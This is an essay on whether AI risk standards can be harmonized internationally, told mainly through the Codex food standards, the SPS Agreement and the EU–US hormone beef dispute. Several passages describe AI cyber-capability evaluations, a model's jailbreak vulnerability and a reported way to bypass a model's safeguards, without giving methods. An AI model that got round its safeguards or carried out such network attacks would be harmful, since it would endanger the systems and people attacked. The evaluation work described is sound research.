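# Harmonizing AI risk standards through science-based international bodies: what food safety shows

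## The question and the concepts it needs

Harmonization means bringing different countries' rules into line with a common international standard. Governments pursue it largely to ease trade, because a firm that meets one shared rule can sell in every market that uses it instead of paying to meet a different rule in each country. In food safety, the standards of one international body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), have served as a benchmark under the treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995, and a government that wants a stricter rule may have to justify it with science. Governments and researchers are now trying to build common standards for the safety of advanced AI. Whether they can do it the way food regulators did depends on what the food system does when two governments disagree about the same product.

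### One product, two conclusions

A rancher in the United States may put a hormone pellet under the skin of a steer's ear, where it dissolves slowly and makes the animal grow faster. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved such implants since the 1950s. In *Steroid Hormone Implants Used for Growth in Food-Producing Animals*, the FDA explains that the meat is safe to eat at any time after treatment. For natural hormones such as oestradiol, it argues that the implant adds very little to what untreated meat and the human body already contain. For synthetic hormones such as zeranol, it required toxicological data and made manufacturers show that residues in the meat stay below a safe level.

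The EU forbids the use of the same hormones as growth promoters, and since 1989 it has applied the ban to imported meat. According to the European Commission's *Hormones in Bovine Meat* (2016), an EU scientific committee reviewed six hormones in 1999 and could not establish a safe threshold for any of them, so even small traces in meat carried a risk. The committee worried most about children before puberty, whose bodies make very little of these hormones, whereas the FDA compares the traces with what people normally produce.

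The AI cases of 2026 only partly match the beef dispute. In October the United States made public an order barring federal civilian agencies from using products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. China's foreign ministry objected that Washington was overstretching the idea of national security (ABC News, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than American ones to hijacking and to jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. But the concerns ABC News reports from the order were where DeepSeek's servers are located and whether Chinese authorities could access American data. The order also left the wider American market open to DeepSeek.

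In an earlier case that went the opposite way, the US government imposed an export ban in June on two models from the American company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Howard, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos, Fable blocked after US bans foreign use*). The Commerce Department had received a report of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and Anthropic disputed the department's concerns, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The department had reached two different judgments of Fable within days. Its own agencies had tested the model and approved it for launch only days before its release, according to people close to the matter in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

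The beef problem could also arise with AI. One government's institute might test a foreign model and find that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. A second government's institute might give the same model more computing time and better tools and find that it can. If the second government then closed its market, the exporting government could accuse it of shielding its own AI firms. That suspicion would be plausible. CAISI assesses what its parent agency, NIST, calls "adversary AI systems", and NIST also describes CAISI as a key element in efforts to advance American leadership in AI, so a foreign developer might reasonably want somebody else to review the results.

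### Standards, regulations and the checks behind them

In everyday speech, a "standard" is any rule about quality or safety, but trade law uses the word more narrowly. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement), which covers most product rules outside food safety, a standard is a document from a recognized body that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and compliance is voluntary. A technical regulation covers similar matters, but compliance is mandatory. The Lao Trade Portal's *Technical Regulations* explains that customs will turn back an import that fails a technical regulation, while one that fails only a standard may still come in.

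Neither document is much use unless someone can check whether the product complies. The TBT Agreement calls this conformity assessment, which includes sampling, testing, inspection, certification and the accreditation of the laboratories involved. Checking can fail even when the rule stays the same, as happened in the beef trade. American exporters ran a programme for cattle raised without hormones so that they could sell to the EU. According to the European Commission, two studies then found hormone residues in meat and liver that had come to Europe under that programme, and the EU imposed extra conditions on imports from 1999.

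A voluntary standard can also gain legal weight without becoming a regulation. Codex texts are not binding until a country writes them into its own law, as Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex* explains. But the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health, presumes that a national measure conforming to a Codex standard is lawful. A government that adopts a more protective measure than Codex does not get this presumption.

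### Harmonization, equivalence and mutual recognition

Harmonization is the most ambitious way to stop differing rules from blocking trade, because governments have to adopt the same rule. If two countries both adopt the Codex standard for canned sardines into law, a cannery can pack the same tin for both. According to Codex Alimentarius' *Trade*, a WTO dispute over sardines depended on that standard as the relevant international standard.

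Under equivalence, countries keep different rules, but the importing government accepts another country's rule because it achieves the same level of protection. The SPS Agreement requires the importer to accept the foreign measure if the exporting country objectively demonstrates this, and the exporter must let the importer's inspectors in to check. The hormone-free cattle programme worked on a similar principle. American law still permitted implants, but the EU agreed to accept beef from herds that never received them because that gave its consumers the protection it wanted. The duty is weaker for products outside the SPS Agreement, where the TBT Agreement only requires governments to give "positive consideration" to accepting each other's regulations as equivalent.

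Under mutual recognition, each government trusts the other's inspectors or laboratories to check whether a product complies, so that nobody has to test it twice. The EU-Canada trade agreement, in the text that Lewik reproduces, refers to such a programme on good manufacturing practice for medicines, which lets one side rely on the other's inspections of drug factories. The two sides can do this without identical medicines laws, but they must trust each other's competence. The TBT Agreement therefore allows a government to accept only results from designated bodies.

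These arrangements need different amounts of agreement. Two countries might accept each other's AI test results even if they never share an AI law, or refuse them despite having identical laws if each thinks the other's testers are careless or biased.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Food regulators split a safety decision into two steps. Risk assessment is the scientific step of working out what harm may occur and how likely it is. Risk management is the political step of deciding how much risk to accept and what to do about it. For food, the SPS Agreement defines risk assessment as evaluating the potential for adverse effects on health from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms. Each government chooses how much risk is acceptable. The treaty calls this choice the "appropriate level of protection", and a note adds that many governments use the term "acceptable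 level of risk".

A hypothetical example shows why the two steps need separating. Suppose every toxicologist agrees that a certain food colouring will cause one extra case of cancer for every million people who eat it over a lifetime. In a country of 60 million people who all eat it, that makes 60 cases. One government may tolerate this, while another may refuse because it thinks nobody should fall ill for the sake of a food's colour. Neither has made a scientific mistake, and further experiments on rats would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the size of the risk.

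The UK had always fully implemented the EU's hormone ban while disagreeing with the scientific evidence behind it, according to *VPC News Release (06/04)* (2006), which the Veterinary Products Committee, a British advisory body, issued with a report on the hormones. British law therefore followed the EU's management of the risk even though British officials rejected its assessment of that risk.

The separation also lets experts at an outside body legitimately review whether an assessment exists, whether its methods are sound and whether the restriction follows from it. They have no special authority to decide how cautious a country should be. Governments therefore remain free to be cautious, but one that wants to protect its farmers in the name of health has to produce evidence.

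In practice the line is less clean. The EU committee of 1999 identified risks that it could not quantify, and science alone does not settle whether a risk of unknown size should count against the product. Some value judgments also enter the assessment itself. When the committee made young children its main concern, it was deciding whom to protect as well as answering a question about biology.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on advanced AI but deliberately make no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts guided the review, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues say they hope governments with different values can work from the same scientific foundation. Food regulators likewise separate scientific assessment from policy decisions.

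### Evaluations and capability thresholds

Much of the evidence for AI risk assessment comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An evaluation may be a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a score, or something closer to an exercise in a simulated setting.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI used both kinds on Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. For the benchmark, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. It never ran code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

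The exercise used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. The institutes concluded from this that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They also noted that the simulation has no active defenders, does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contains a path that its builders put in for the attacker to find.

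Such scores depend partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and other effort testers use to get a model's best performance. In this test, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The institutes also switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.

A score matters to regulators once a rule refers to it. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a rule or safeguard is meant to apply. Leading developers have written such thresholds into their policies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. Some thresholds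 are still undefined; one company framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists capabilities that could pose serious risks but for which the threshold and the safeguards "are not clear at present".

Governments have often used the amount of computation that went into training a model as a stand-in for its capabilities, since computation is easier to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. The voluntary US framework of June 2026 for testing models before release comes closer to a capability threshold, but it doesn't set a number. The former White House adviser David Sacks said the government would review only models with "a meaningful step-change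 in cyber capabilities", according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*.

A binding rule might bar any model from the market if it completes the simulated network attack in five or more of ten attempts. Kimi K3, with one success, would be allowed, while the models with six and seven would be barred. But suppose a model succeeds exactly half the time in the long run. If the attempts are independent, a laboratory that runs ten of them will count five or more successes about 62 percent of the time, and four or fewer about 38 percent. Two equally careful laboratories will then reach opposite verdicts in 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 of cases, or about 47 percent. Running more attempts would reduce the range of models affected, but a model right at the threshold would still pass or fail with nearly equal probability. Two governments could therefore end up in a trade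 dispute even if they did not differ in values, competence or good faith.

Food law has similar rules. Laboratories also check food against a number, the maximum residue limit, which is the highest concentration of a drug or pesticide residue that a rule permits in a food. But a residue reaches the consumer as a dose, whereas a score for hacking ability measures a capability that does harm only when someone uses it or a model acts on it unprompted. How often that will happen has to be estimated separately.

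Governments could also agree on the test and keep their own rules. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for this. Some jurisdictions would require evaluations and others would leave them voluntary, but if the evaluations varied little, developers would save money and regulators could compare results. The joint test of Kimi K3 was a small example, in which two governments endorsed one set of scores without being required to act on them.

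### Who does what in the food system

In the food system, expert committees assess risks and separate institutions make the rules. The committee for food additives and veterinary drug residues is JECFA, whose scientists advise on behalf of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). JECFA can estimate how much of a substance people may safely eat.

Codex, a commission of governments that the FAO and the WHO established, adopts the standards. Its 189 members (188 countries and the EU) take the experts' advice and decide what the common standard will be, so governments are responsible for risk management at the international level.

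A trade court judges departures from the standards. A WTO member can bring a case when it believes another member's food rule is blocking its exports without good reason. A panel hears the case, and the Appellate Body reviews the panel's reading of the law. Panelists are seldom toxicologists, so under the SPS Agreement they should seek advice from scientific experts, whom they choose in consultation with both governments.

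## Codex and the SPS Agreement, 1963 to 1995

For its first three decades, Codex wrote standards that governments could ignore. It first met in 1963, when many organizations and national authorities were each writing food standards. Its founders hoped that shared standards would protect consumers and reduce trade barriers, according to Codex Alimentarius. Members were supposed to tell the Codex secretariat which standards they accepted, but few did. Codex had 138 members at the time of its 1991 session, but only five countries (Cuba, Iran, Morocco, New Zealand and Thailand) had sent in replies about food standards since the previous session, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1991). Several delegations added information at the meeting.

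The SPS Agreement gave Codex texts legal consequences in 1995. The standards still pending that year included limits for hormones in beef, an issue Europe and the United States had disputed since the 1980s.

### How Codex makes a standard

A Codex standard passes through eight steps. The WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997), the report of the panel that later heard the beef dispute, describes them as they stood in the mid-1990s. At Step 1, Codex decides to develop a standard and picks a committee to handle it. At Step 2, the secretariat arranges a first draft, and for veterinary drugs JECFA recommends the residue limits. Members comment on the draft at Step 3. At Step 4, a specialist committee of government delegations revises the text in response. For veterinary drugs, this is the Codex Committee on Residues of Veterinary Drugs in Foods. At Step 5, Codex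 or its executive committee approves the text as a draft standard.

The cycle then repeats. Governments comment again at Step 6, this time also on how the standard might affect their economic interests. The specialist committee reviews those comments at Step 7, and Codex makes the final decision at Step 8. Members normally adopt a standard by consensus, but any member can ask for a vote, in which case a majority is enough.

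JECFA's scientists serve as individuals, while everyone else in the process represents a government. The United States, for instance, chaired the veterinary drugs committee while it was handling the hormone limits, even though American ranchers had an obvious interest in the result. Governments cannot change JECFA's toxicology findings, but they have several chances to delay a standard or vote it down. JECFA recommended limits for zeranol, one of the synthetic hormones, in 1987, and Codex took eight years to adopt them.

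### From a monkey study to a limit on beef

JECFA had considered zeranol twice before 1987. The first time, it declined to evaluate the drug because the necessary documents were missing. The second time, it accepted zeranol provisionally and asked for cancer studies in two rodent species and a study in primates to find a dose with no hormonal effect. JECFA's *Zeranol* describes the evidence submitted in response.

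In the mouse study, groups of 50 males and 50 females ate food containing zeranol for two years. Eight males in the highest-dose group developed pituitary tumours, compared with one in the untreated group and 28 in a group given the natural hormone oestradiol. The rat study found no increase in tumours. JECFA then had to decide how zeranol caused the tumours in mice. If it damaged DNA directly, even a tiny dose might add some risk, and no safe dose could be set. Eight of nine laboratory tests for genetic damage were negative, and one, in bacteria, was positive. JECFA concluded that the tumours came from zeranol's oestrogen-like action, so a dose too small to have a hormonal effect would not cause tumours.

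All the later arithmetic depends on this inference. The EU committee disagreed with it in 1999, when it could not find a safe threshold for any of the six hormones.

To find the dose, researchers used 18 female monkeys whose ovaries they had removed. Without ovaries, the monkeys made very little oestrogen, so the effect of a small added amount was easier to see. Three groups received 0.05, 0.5 or 5 milligrams of zeranol per kilogram of body weight every day for 13 weeks. The two higher doses changed the cells lining the vagina, a sign of oestrogen activity, but the lowest did not. JECFA therefore took 0.05 milligrams, or 50 micrograms (µg), per kilogram as the level with no hormonal effect.

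It divided this by a safety factor of 100, the usual figure when long-term animal studies are available. The factor allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals and for differences among people. The result is the acceptable daily intake:

50 µg/kg ÷ 100 = 0.5 µg per kilogram of body weight per day

For a person of 60 kg, the weight Codex uses as its standard, the ceiling is 30 µg a day.

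The choice of animal mattered as much as the safety factor. In female monkeys that still had their ovaries, the level with no hormonal effect was 5 milligrams per kilogram, a hundred times higher than in the animals JECFA used. If JECFA had used those monkeys, the same safety factor would have given an acceptable intake of 50 µg per kilogram. It chose the more sensitive animals and reasonably called this conservative. But the experiment had no untreated control group, so the researchers compared the monkeys with their own earlier measurements. Much of JECFA's evidence also consisted of unpublished reports that the company International Minerals & Chemical had submitted to the WHO.

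American regulators agree with JECFA that zeranol is safe in beef, but they set a different ceiling on intake. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Zeranol* (2019) puts the acceptable daily intake in the United States at 1.25 µg per kilogram, two and a half times JECFA's figure, and does not require any residue limit for cattle.

An inspector testing a piece of liver needs a limit expressed as a concentration, so JECFA converted the daily intake into one. It assumed that a person weighing 70 kg eats 500 grams of meat, a large amount, every day for life. That person can safely take in 35 µg of zeranol a day, so meat could safely contain up to 70 µg per kilogram.

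Codex set its limits far lower than that. According to the WTO panel report, properly treated cattle had average residues of at most 0.2 µg per kilogram in muscle and 10 µg in liver. A maximum residue limit is meant both to hold farmers to good practice and to keep consumers under the ceiling, so Codex set the limit for liver at 10 µg. Routine laboratory methods could not detect 0.2 µg in muscle, so Codex raised that limit to 2 µg to let laboratories enforce it.

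The intake at those limits is easy to check. Suppose a 60 kg adult eats 300 grams of muscle and 100 grams of liver every day, and all of it contains exactly as much zeranol as Codex permits:

(0.3 kg × 2 µg/kg) + (0.1 kg × 10 µg/kg) = 0.6 µg + 1.0 µg = 1.6 µg

This is about a nineteenth of the 30 µg ceiling. A 15 kg child would have a ceiling of 7.5 µg and could eat the same adult portions without reaching a quarter of it. A steak with 5 µg per kilogram would exceed the Codex limit, and an inspector would have good reason to suspect that the farmer had misused the implant. But by JECFA's reasoning, the steak would not be dangerous to eat.

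JECFA set no numerical limits for the three natural hormones (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone). IPCS INCHEM's *Recommendations on compounds on the agenda*, which lists the results of the 1987 meeting, gives both the acceptable intake and the residue level for these hormones as "unnecessary". People produce these hormones in varying amounts, and JECFA thought residues from properly treated cattle were unlikely to be a hazard. Laboratories also had no practical way to tell an implanted natural hormone from the animal's own, so a limit would have been hard to enforce. For the synthetic hormone trenbolone, JECFA set a temporary figure and asked for more data by 1990, then replaced the figure in 1989 with an acceptable intake of 0.02 µg per kilogram. It did not assess melengestrol acetate, the sixth hormone in the beef dispute, so Codex had no standard for it.

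At the same meeting, the committee declined to set any intake level for the antibiotic chloramphenicol because it could not give an assurance that residues would be safe for sensitive people, who might develop a serious blood disease.

### The first beef conflict

Europeans became suspicious of hormones in meat after some schoolchildren in northern Italy showed signs of early puberty in 1977. Investigators suspected that the children's school lunches contained meat from illegally treated animals, but they never proved it because nobody had kept samples of the meals. In 1980, DES, an illegal synthetic oestrogen, turned up in baby food made from veal. French veal producers had also been using DES illegally. Consumer organizations called for a boycott, and the veal market slumped.

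Before its dispute with the United States, the EU already had a problem harmonizing its own members' rules on growth hormones. Italy, Denmark and the Netherlands prohibited the hormones altogether, while France and the United Kingdom allowed them. Countries that allowed them complained that the others' bans were barriers to trade.

The WTO panel report traces the EU's response from a 1981 directive that banned hormones for fattening but let national rules continue for five of them, including zeranol, until scientists had reported. The scientific group, led by Professor Lamming, found in a 1982 interim report that the three natural hormones would not harm consumers if farmers used them under appropriate conditions, and that some data on zeranol and trenbolone were still missing. Three other EU scientific committees backed these conclusions but stressed the need for proper controls. In 1984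 the European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore proposed allowing controlled use of the natural hormones. The European Parliament and the member governments rejected the proposal.

The governments adopted a directive at the end of 1985 banning all five hormones as growth promoters. The European Court of Justice annulled it on procedural grounds, and the governments adopted it again in March 1988. Vets could still use the natural hormones to treat individual animals.

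The EU's politicians had thus overruled the EU's own scientists. The European Parliament's 1989 inquiry, the Pimenta Report, supported a total ban partly on health grounds, although an American rancher could reasonably have concluded that the ban had nothing to do with health. One of the report's main reasons was that nothing else would restore consumers' confidence in meat. It also called for regulators to consider whether growth promoters were needed and socially desirable, and another parliamentary report that year proposed adding a "fourth hurdle" of this kind to the usual tests of safety, quality and efficacy. These arguments were not scientific, but the inquiry also made a claim about risk that could have been tested. It pointed out that the scientists had assumed strict conditions of use, which it thought farmers would not meet, and that unsupervised injections and wrong doses could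 harm people even if correct doses were harmless.

Nobody did so in an international forum. The only rules available were in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the WTO, and in a separate standards code, the Tokyo Round Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. In March 1987 the United States raised the ban under this code. It argued that the ban lacked scientific support and asked for a group of technical experts to examine the question. The EU replied that giving hormones to cattle was a production method, and that the code restricted rules about production methods only when countries used them to evade it. The EU would accept a panel only on that legal point. The United States did not get its experts, and the case went no further.

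On 1 January 1989 the United States imposed duties of 100 percent on a list of European products. The EU then asked for a panel to review the duties, and the United States refused. Later that year a joint task force arranged for imports of beef certified as hormone-free, and the United States then removed some products from the list. The remaining duties lasted until July 1996.

The code had failed partly because either government could refuse the procedure that the other wanted, so no tribunal ruled on the ban. The code's treatment of production methods also gave the EU a reasonable argument that most of it did not apply. Joining the code was optional, so even a ruling would have settled the law only for its signatories.

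### What the SPS Agreement requires

Negotiators drafted the SPS Agreement during the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO. GATT already allowed trade restrictions necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. According to the American account in the WTO panel report, the negotiators first tried to spell out what this exception meant. In December 1991 their draft was still a decision interpreting GATT. They chose that form because they wanted the rules to bind every GATT country, which an optional code would not have done. In 1992, once it seemed possible to combine all the results of the Round into one package, they turned the draft into a separate treaty.

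The SPS Agreement covers a measure only if its purpose is listed in Annex A. The listed purposes are protecting animals or plants from pests and diseases; protecting people or animals from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or feed; protecting people from diseases carried by animals, plants or their products; and limiting other damage from pests. The danger must arise within the government's own territory. A footnote includes residues of veterinary drugs among contaminants, so the treaty covers measures on hormones in beef. A ban on foreign eggs because the hens live in cramped cages would fall outside it, and so would a ban on an AI model because it can break into computer networks.

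The same annex counts rules about "processes and production methods" as SPS measures if they serve one of its listed purposes, so the EU could no longer defend a hormone ban by saying it only concerned how farmers raise cattle.

**Article 2.2** allows governments to apply a measure only to the extent necessary to protect life or health. They must base it on scientific principles and may not maintain it without sufficient scientific evidence, unless Article 5.7 applies. Because the evidence requirement covers maintaining a measure, it also applies to rules adopted before the treaty. The EU had adopted its ban years earlier, but it would need evidence for as long as it kept the ban in force.

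Article 3.1 of the SPS Agreement requires governments to base their measures on international standards where these exist. For food safety, Annex A defines these standards as Codex's texts on additives, drug and pesticide residues, contaminants, methods of analysis and sampling, and hygienic practice. Other bodies set the standards for animal and plant health.

Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to a Codex standard is deemed necessary to protect health and is presumed to comply with both the SPS Agreement and GATT. If a country wrote the Codex limit of 2 µg of zeranol per kilogram of muscle into law, an exporter would find it hard to challenge that limit as too strict.

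Article 3.3 allows governments to adopt more protection than Codex offers "if there is a scientific justification", or as a consequence of the level of protection they have chosen in line with Article 5. Both grounds require evidence, although the word "or" might suggest otherwise. Article 5 requires a risk assessment, and under a footnote, a scientific justification exists wherever a government has examined the available scientific information and determined that the international standard is not sufficient for its chosen level of protection. The drafting left many questions for the tribunals in the hormone case, including how closely a measure must follow a standard to be "based on" it.

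Under Article 4, on equivalence, an exporting country can demand that an importer accept rules the exporter has proved equivalent, and can also demand talks on a formal agreement to recognize particular measures. Proving equivalence requires knowing what level of protection the importer is aiming for, so an importer that keeps this vague makes the proof much harder. The treaty partly addresses this by requiring every government to run an enquiry point that answers reasonable questions about how it determined its level of protection.

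Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires governments to base their measures on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances", and to take into account the assessment techniques of the relevant international organizations. JECFA's methods therefore matter in law, as well as its numbers. For a pest or an animal disease, a government must evaluate how likely it is to enter and spread, and the biological and economic consequences. For a substance in food, it must evaluate only the "potential" for harm to health, which sounds like a less demanding requirement.

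Article 5.2 lists what an assessment must consider, including production methods and methods of inspection, sampling and testing. The Pimenta Report's concern about careless farmers could fit here, but its concern about consumer confidence has no obvious place in the list. Article 5.3 requires governments to consider economic factors, such as lost production and the cost of eradication, but only when they are protecting animals or plants.

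Article 5.5 requires governments to avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable differences in caution across situations if these result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Suppose a country bans imported beef because a residue might cause one cancer per million people, but allows local smoked fish that causes ten. It would have to justify the difference. The difference might still be defensible, for example if people know that smoked fish carries a risk and choose to eat it anyway. The treaty requires its committee of member governments to write guidelines on consistency that take account of the "exceptional character" of health risks that people accept voluntarily.

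**Article 5.6** says that a measure may not restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires. Under a footnote, the complaining country must identify another measure that is reasonably available, achieves the same level of protection and is significantly less restrictive. Testing shipments at the border might be such an alternative to a ban on zeranol, because a laboratory can identify its residues. Testing would not work for implanted oestradiol if the importer wanted none at all, because it is hard to tell apart from the oestradiol the animal produces naturally.

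Article 5.7 allows a government to adopt a provisional measure, such as a precautionary ban, when the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient. The measure must be based on the pertinent information available, including other countries' measures. The government must then seek the additional information it needs for a more objective risk assessment and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". The treaty does not specify how long that is, or how to distinguish insufficient evidence from evidence that is merely disputed. Tribunals spent the following years working out both.

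Under Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement, a panel may consult individual scientists, set up an advisory group of technical experts, or ask the relevant international organizations, either at the request of one side or on its own initiative. The United States had asked for such a group in 1987 and failed to get it. Under the new system, one government's objection could not stop the panel, and a losing government could not block the result by itself. WTO members adopt a panel report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus to reject it.

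### Voluntary texts with legal consequences

Codex standards remained voluntary, and the treaty's preamble says it is not intended to require governments to change their level of protection. Before 1995, Codex's own rules required a government that departed from a standard only to send a notification, and few did. Afterwards, if the government's rule was stricter than the standard and hurt another member's exports, that member could demand the government's reasons under Article 5.8 and then take the rule to a panel.

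Smaller duties also encouraged governments to follow Codex standards. If a government planned a food rule that differed substantially from the Codex text and might significantly affect other members' trade, it had to notify them early and consider their comments. A country that barred a food because it had not yet approved an additive had to consider admitting the food on the basis of the international standard until it decided.

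Delegations at Codex soon noticed that their texts could matter at the WTO. The Codex Alimentarius Commission reported that at the 1995 session France reserved its position on a set of standards for cereals, pulses and related products because the WTO might use their optional provisions as a reference. Members also observed that advisory provisions about food quality, which Codex had moved into appendices so that nobody would have to accept them, counted as a "standard" under the TBT Agreement. On another occasion, some delegations wanted to change a text's title to avoid unexpected consequences at the WTO. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the WTO's representative told them that such nuances would probably not matter, and that governments with stricter measures than Codex might have to justify the difference if challenged.

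Annex A of the treaty refers to standards "established by" Codex and does not distinguish between those that every member supported and those that narrowly passed a vote.

### The votes on hormones

Codex had already refused to adopt the hormone limits once, in July 1991, when the limits for the three natural hormones and zeranol reached Step 8. The Netherlands, speaking for the EU countries present, opposed them in principle because the EU had banned these substances as growth promoters, but it did not object to JECFA's evaluation. Supporters of the limits replied that Codex had always based its work on science and that any country could still prohibit hormones at home. They also warned that the Uruguay Round negotiators had recognized Codex as the main technical body because it kept to scientific principles.

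Finland, Norway and Sweden did not allow hormones for growth promotion, yet all three accepted JECFA's evaluation and voted for the limits. They saw no contradiction between accepting the residues as safe in an international standard and choosing not to allow the hormones at home. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, only 12 countries voted for the limits, while 27 voted against and 9 abstained.

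The limits came before Codex again in July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, and now included trenbolone. Earlier in the same session, members had argued at length over how far Codex should rely on science. They eventually adopted four statements of principle, which are reproduced in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *General Decisions of the Commission*. Codex would base its standards on "sound scientific analysis and evidence". It would also consider, where appropriate, "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and to fair practices in the food trade. Codex noted that food labelling could help with both of these aims. Members that agreed on the necessary level of health protection but differed about other considerations could abstain from accepting a standard "without necessarily preventing the decision by Codex".

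The last statement could almost describe the hormone dispute. In 1991 the EU had voted down the limits for reasons other than the health assessment, which it had not contested. Under the new principle, a country in that position could decline to accept the standard without blocking it for everyone else. Spain, on behalf of the EU's members, tried to have the statement deleted. A working group discussed its wording without reaching a conclusion, and Codex adopted the original draft over the EU's opposition.

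The statements left open which factors are legitimate. A government could argue that consumer distrust of hormones bears on fair practices in trade, and an exporter could answer that a protectionist would appeal to the same distrust. Codex later limited such arguments. Under criteria in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Statements Of Principle Concerning The Role Of Science*, members have to support economic concerns with quantifiable data, and other factors should not create unjustified trade barriers. Consumers International's *The Role of Science and "Other Factors" in Codex Decisions* (1998) raised an objection from the consumer side, treating value judgments as already embedded in the science and in risk assessment. JECFA's choice of which monkeys to rely on is a reasonable example, since it changed the answer a hundredfold.

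When the hormone limits came before Codex, EU members wanted to postpone the decision until after a scientific conference the EU was organizing for later that year. Their motion failed by 28 votes to 31, with 5 abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot on the limits themselves, and a majority agreed. Codex adopted them by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

New toxicology cannot explain the reversal on zeranol and the three natural hormones, because JECFA's assessment of them was the same one that members had rejected four years earlier. Higher turnout explains part of it, since 69 countries voted in 1995 and only 48 in 1991. Some governments had also changed position. Because the ballot on the limits was secret, the best evidence of who moved is the open vote on postponement. China, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, which had voted against the limits in 1991, opposed postponement,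 as did eight of the nine countries that had abstained in 1991. Finland and Sweden, which had since joined the EU, moved the other way and voted to postpone. The new trade treaty had made the decision more important to both beef exporters and the EU, but the records do not show how many votes it changed.

The next item concerned limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that increases milk production. The EU's members again moved to postpone a decision, and this time they succeeded by 33 votes to 31.

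According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report, the European Commission's observer called it regrettable that Codex had taken such an important decision on beef in secret after promising more transparency. He said that the vote cast doubt on the value of Codex standards and warned that the EU might rethink its participation. Several EU governments distanced themselves from the threat, and the United Kingdom from the entire statement. The narrow margin gave his doubts some support, since two countries changing sides would have produced a tie, and the 33 votes in favour amounted to less than a quarter of Codex's 1991 membership. His scientific case was weaker, because the conference the EU had wanted to wait for found no evidence of possible health risks from the natural hormones and found that residues of zeranol and trenbolone were well below the levels regarded as safe.

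In October 1995, a member of the British parliament asked what the government would do about the new Codex limits. The minister, Angela Browning, replied that Codex decisions did not bind its members and that the European ban still applied to both home-produced and imported meat (Hansard, 1995). She was right that Codex decisions were not binding, but the SPS Agreement now required the EU to justify having a ban that went further than an international standard. On 26 January 1996, the United States asked for consultations at the WTO over the ban.

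## The hormone beef ruling, 1996 to 1999

Canada brought its own WTO complaint against the EU's hormone ban later in 1996, and the same three panelists heard it together with the American case. In August 1997 they found that the ban broke the SPS Agreement in three ways. It was not based on the Codex standards, it was not based on a risk assessment, and it was arbitrarily stricter than the EU's rules on comparable risks, in a way that restricted trade. The EU appealed, and in January 1998 the Appellate Body reversed the first and third findings but upheld the second, which was enough on its own to make the ban unlawful.

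The ban covered beef from cattle given any of six hormones to promote growth. Codex had adopted standards for five of them by a narrow vote in 1995, but had none for the sixth, melengestrol acetate (MGA), a feed additive. European farmers had to obey the same ban, but it shut out most North American beef because about 70 percent of the beef produced in the United States and Canada came from treated cattle, a figure the EU itself cited.

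### The scientific evidence

The United States argued that the EU had never produced an assessment identifying any risk from hormones used properly. Several studies the EU submitted supported this. The Lamming group had cleared the three natural hormones in 1982, and JECFA had since found that all five hormones it examined were safe when farmers followed good veterinary practice.

The EU's better evidence was a set of 1987 reviews by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which showed that these kinds of hormones can cause cancer. The EU also offered articles and opinions by individual scientists, seven of whom were members of its own delegation. The EU argued that any added risk of cancer, even one in a million, entitled a government to act. It also argued that farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors would struggle to catch them.

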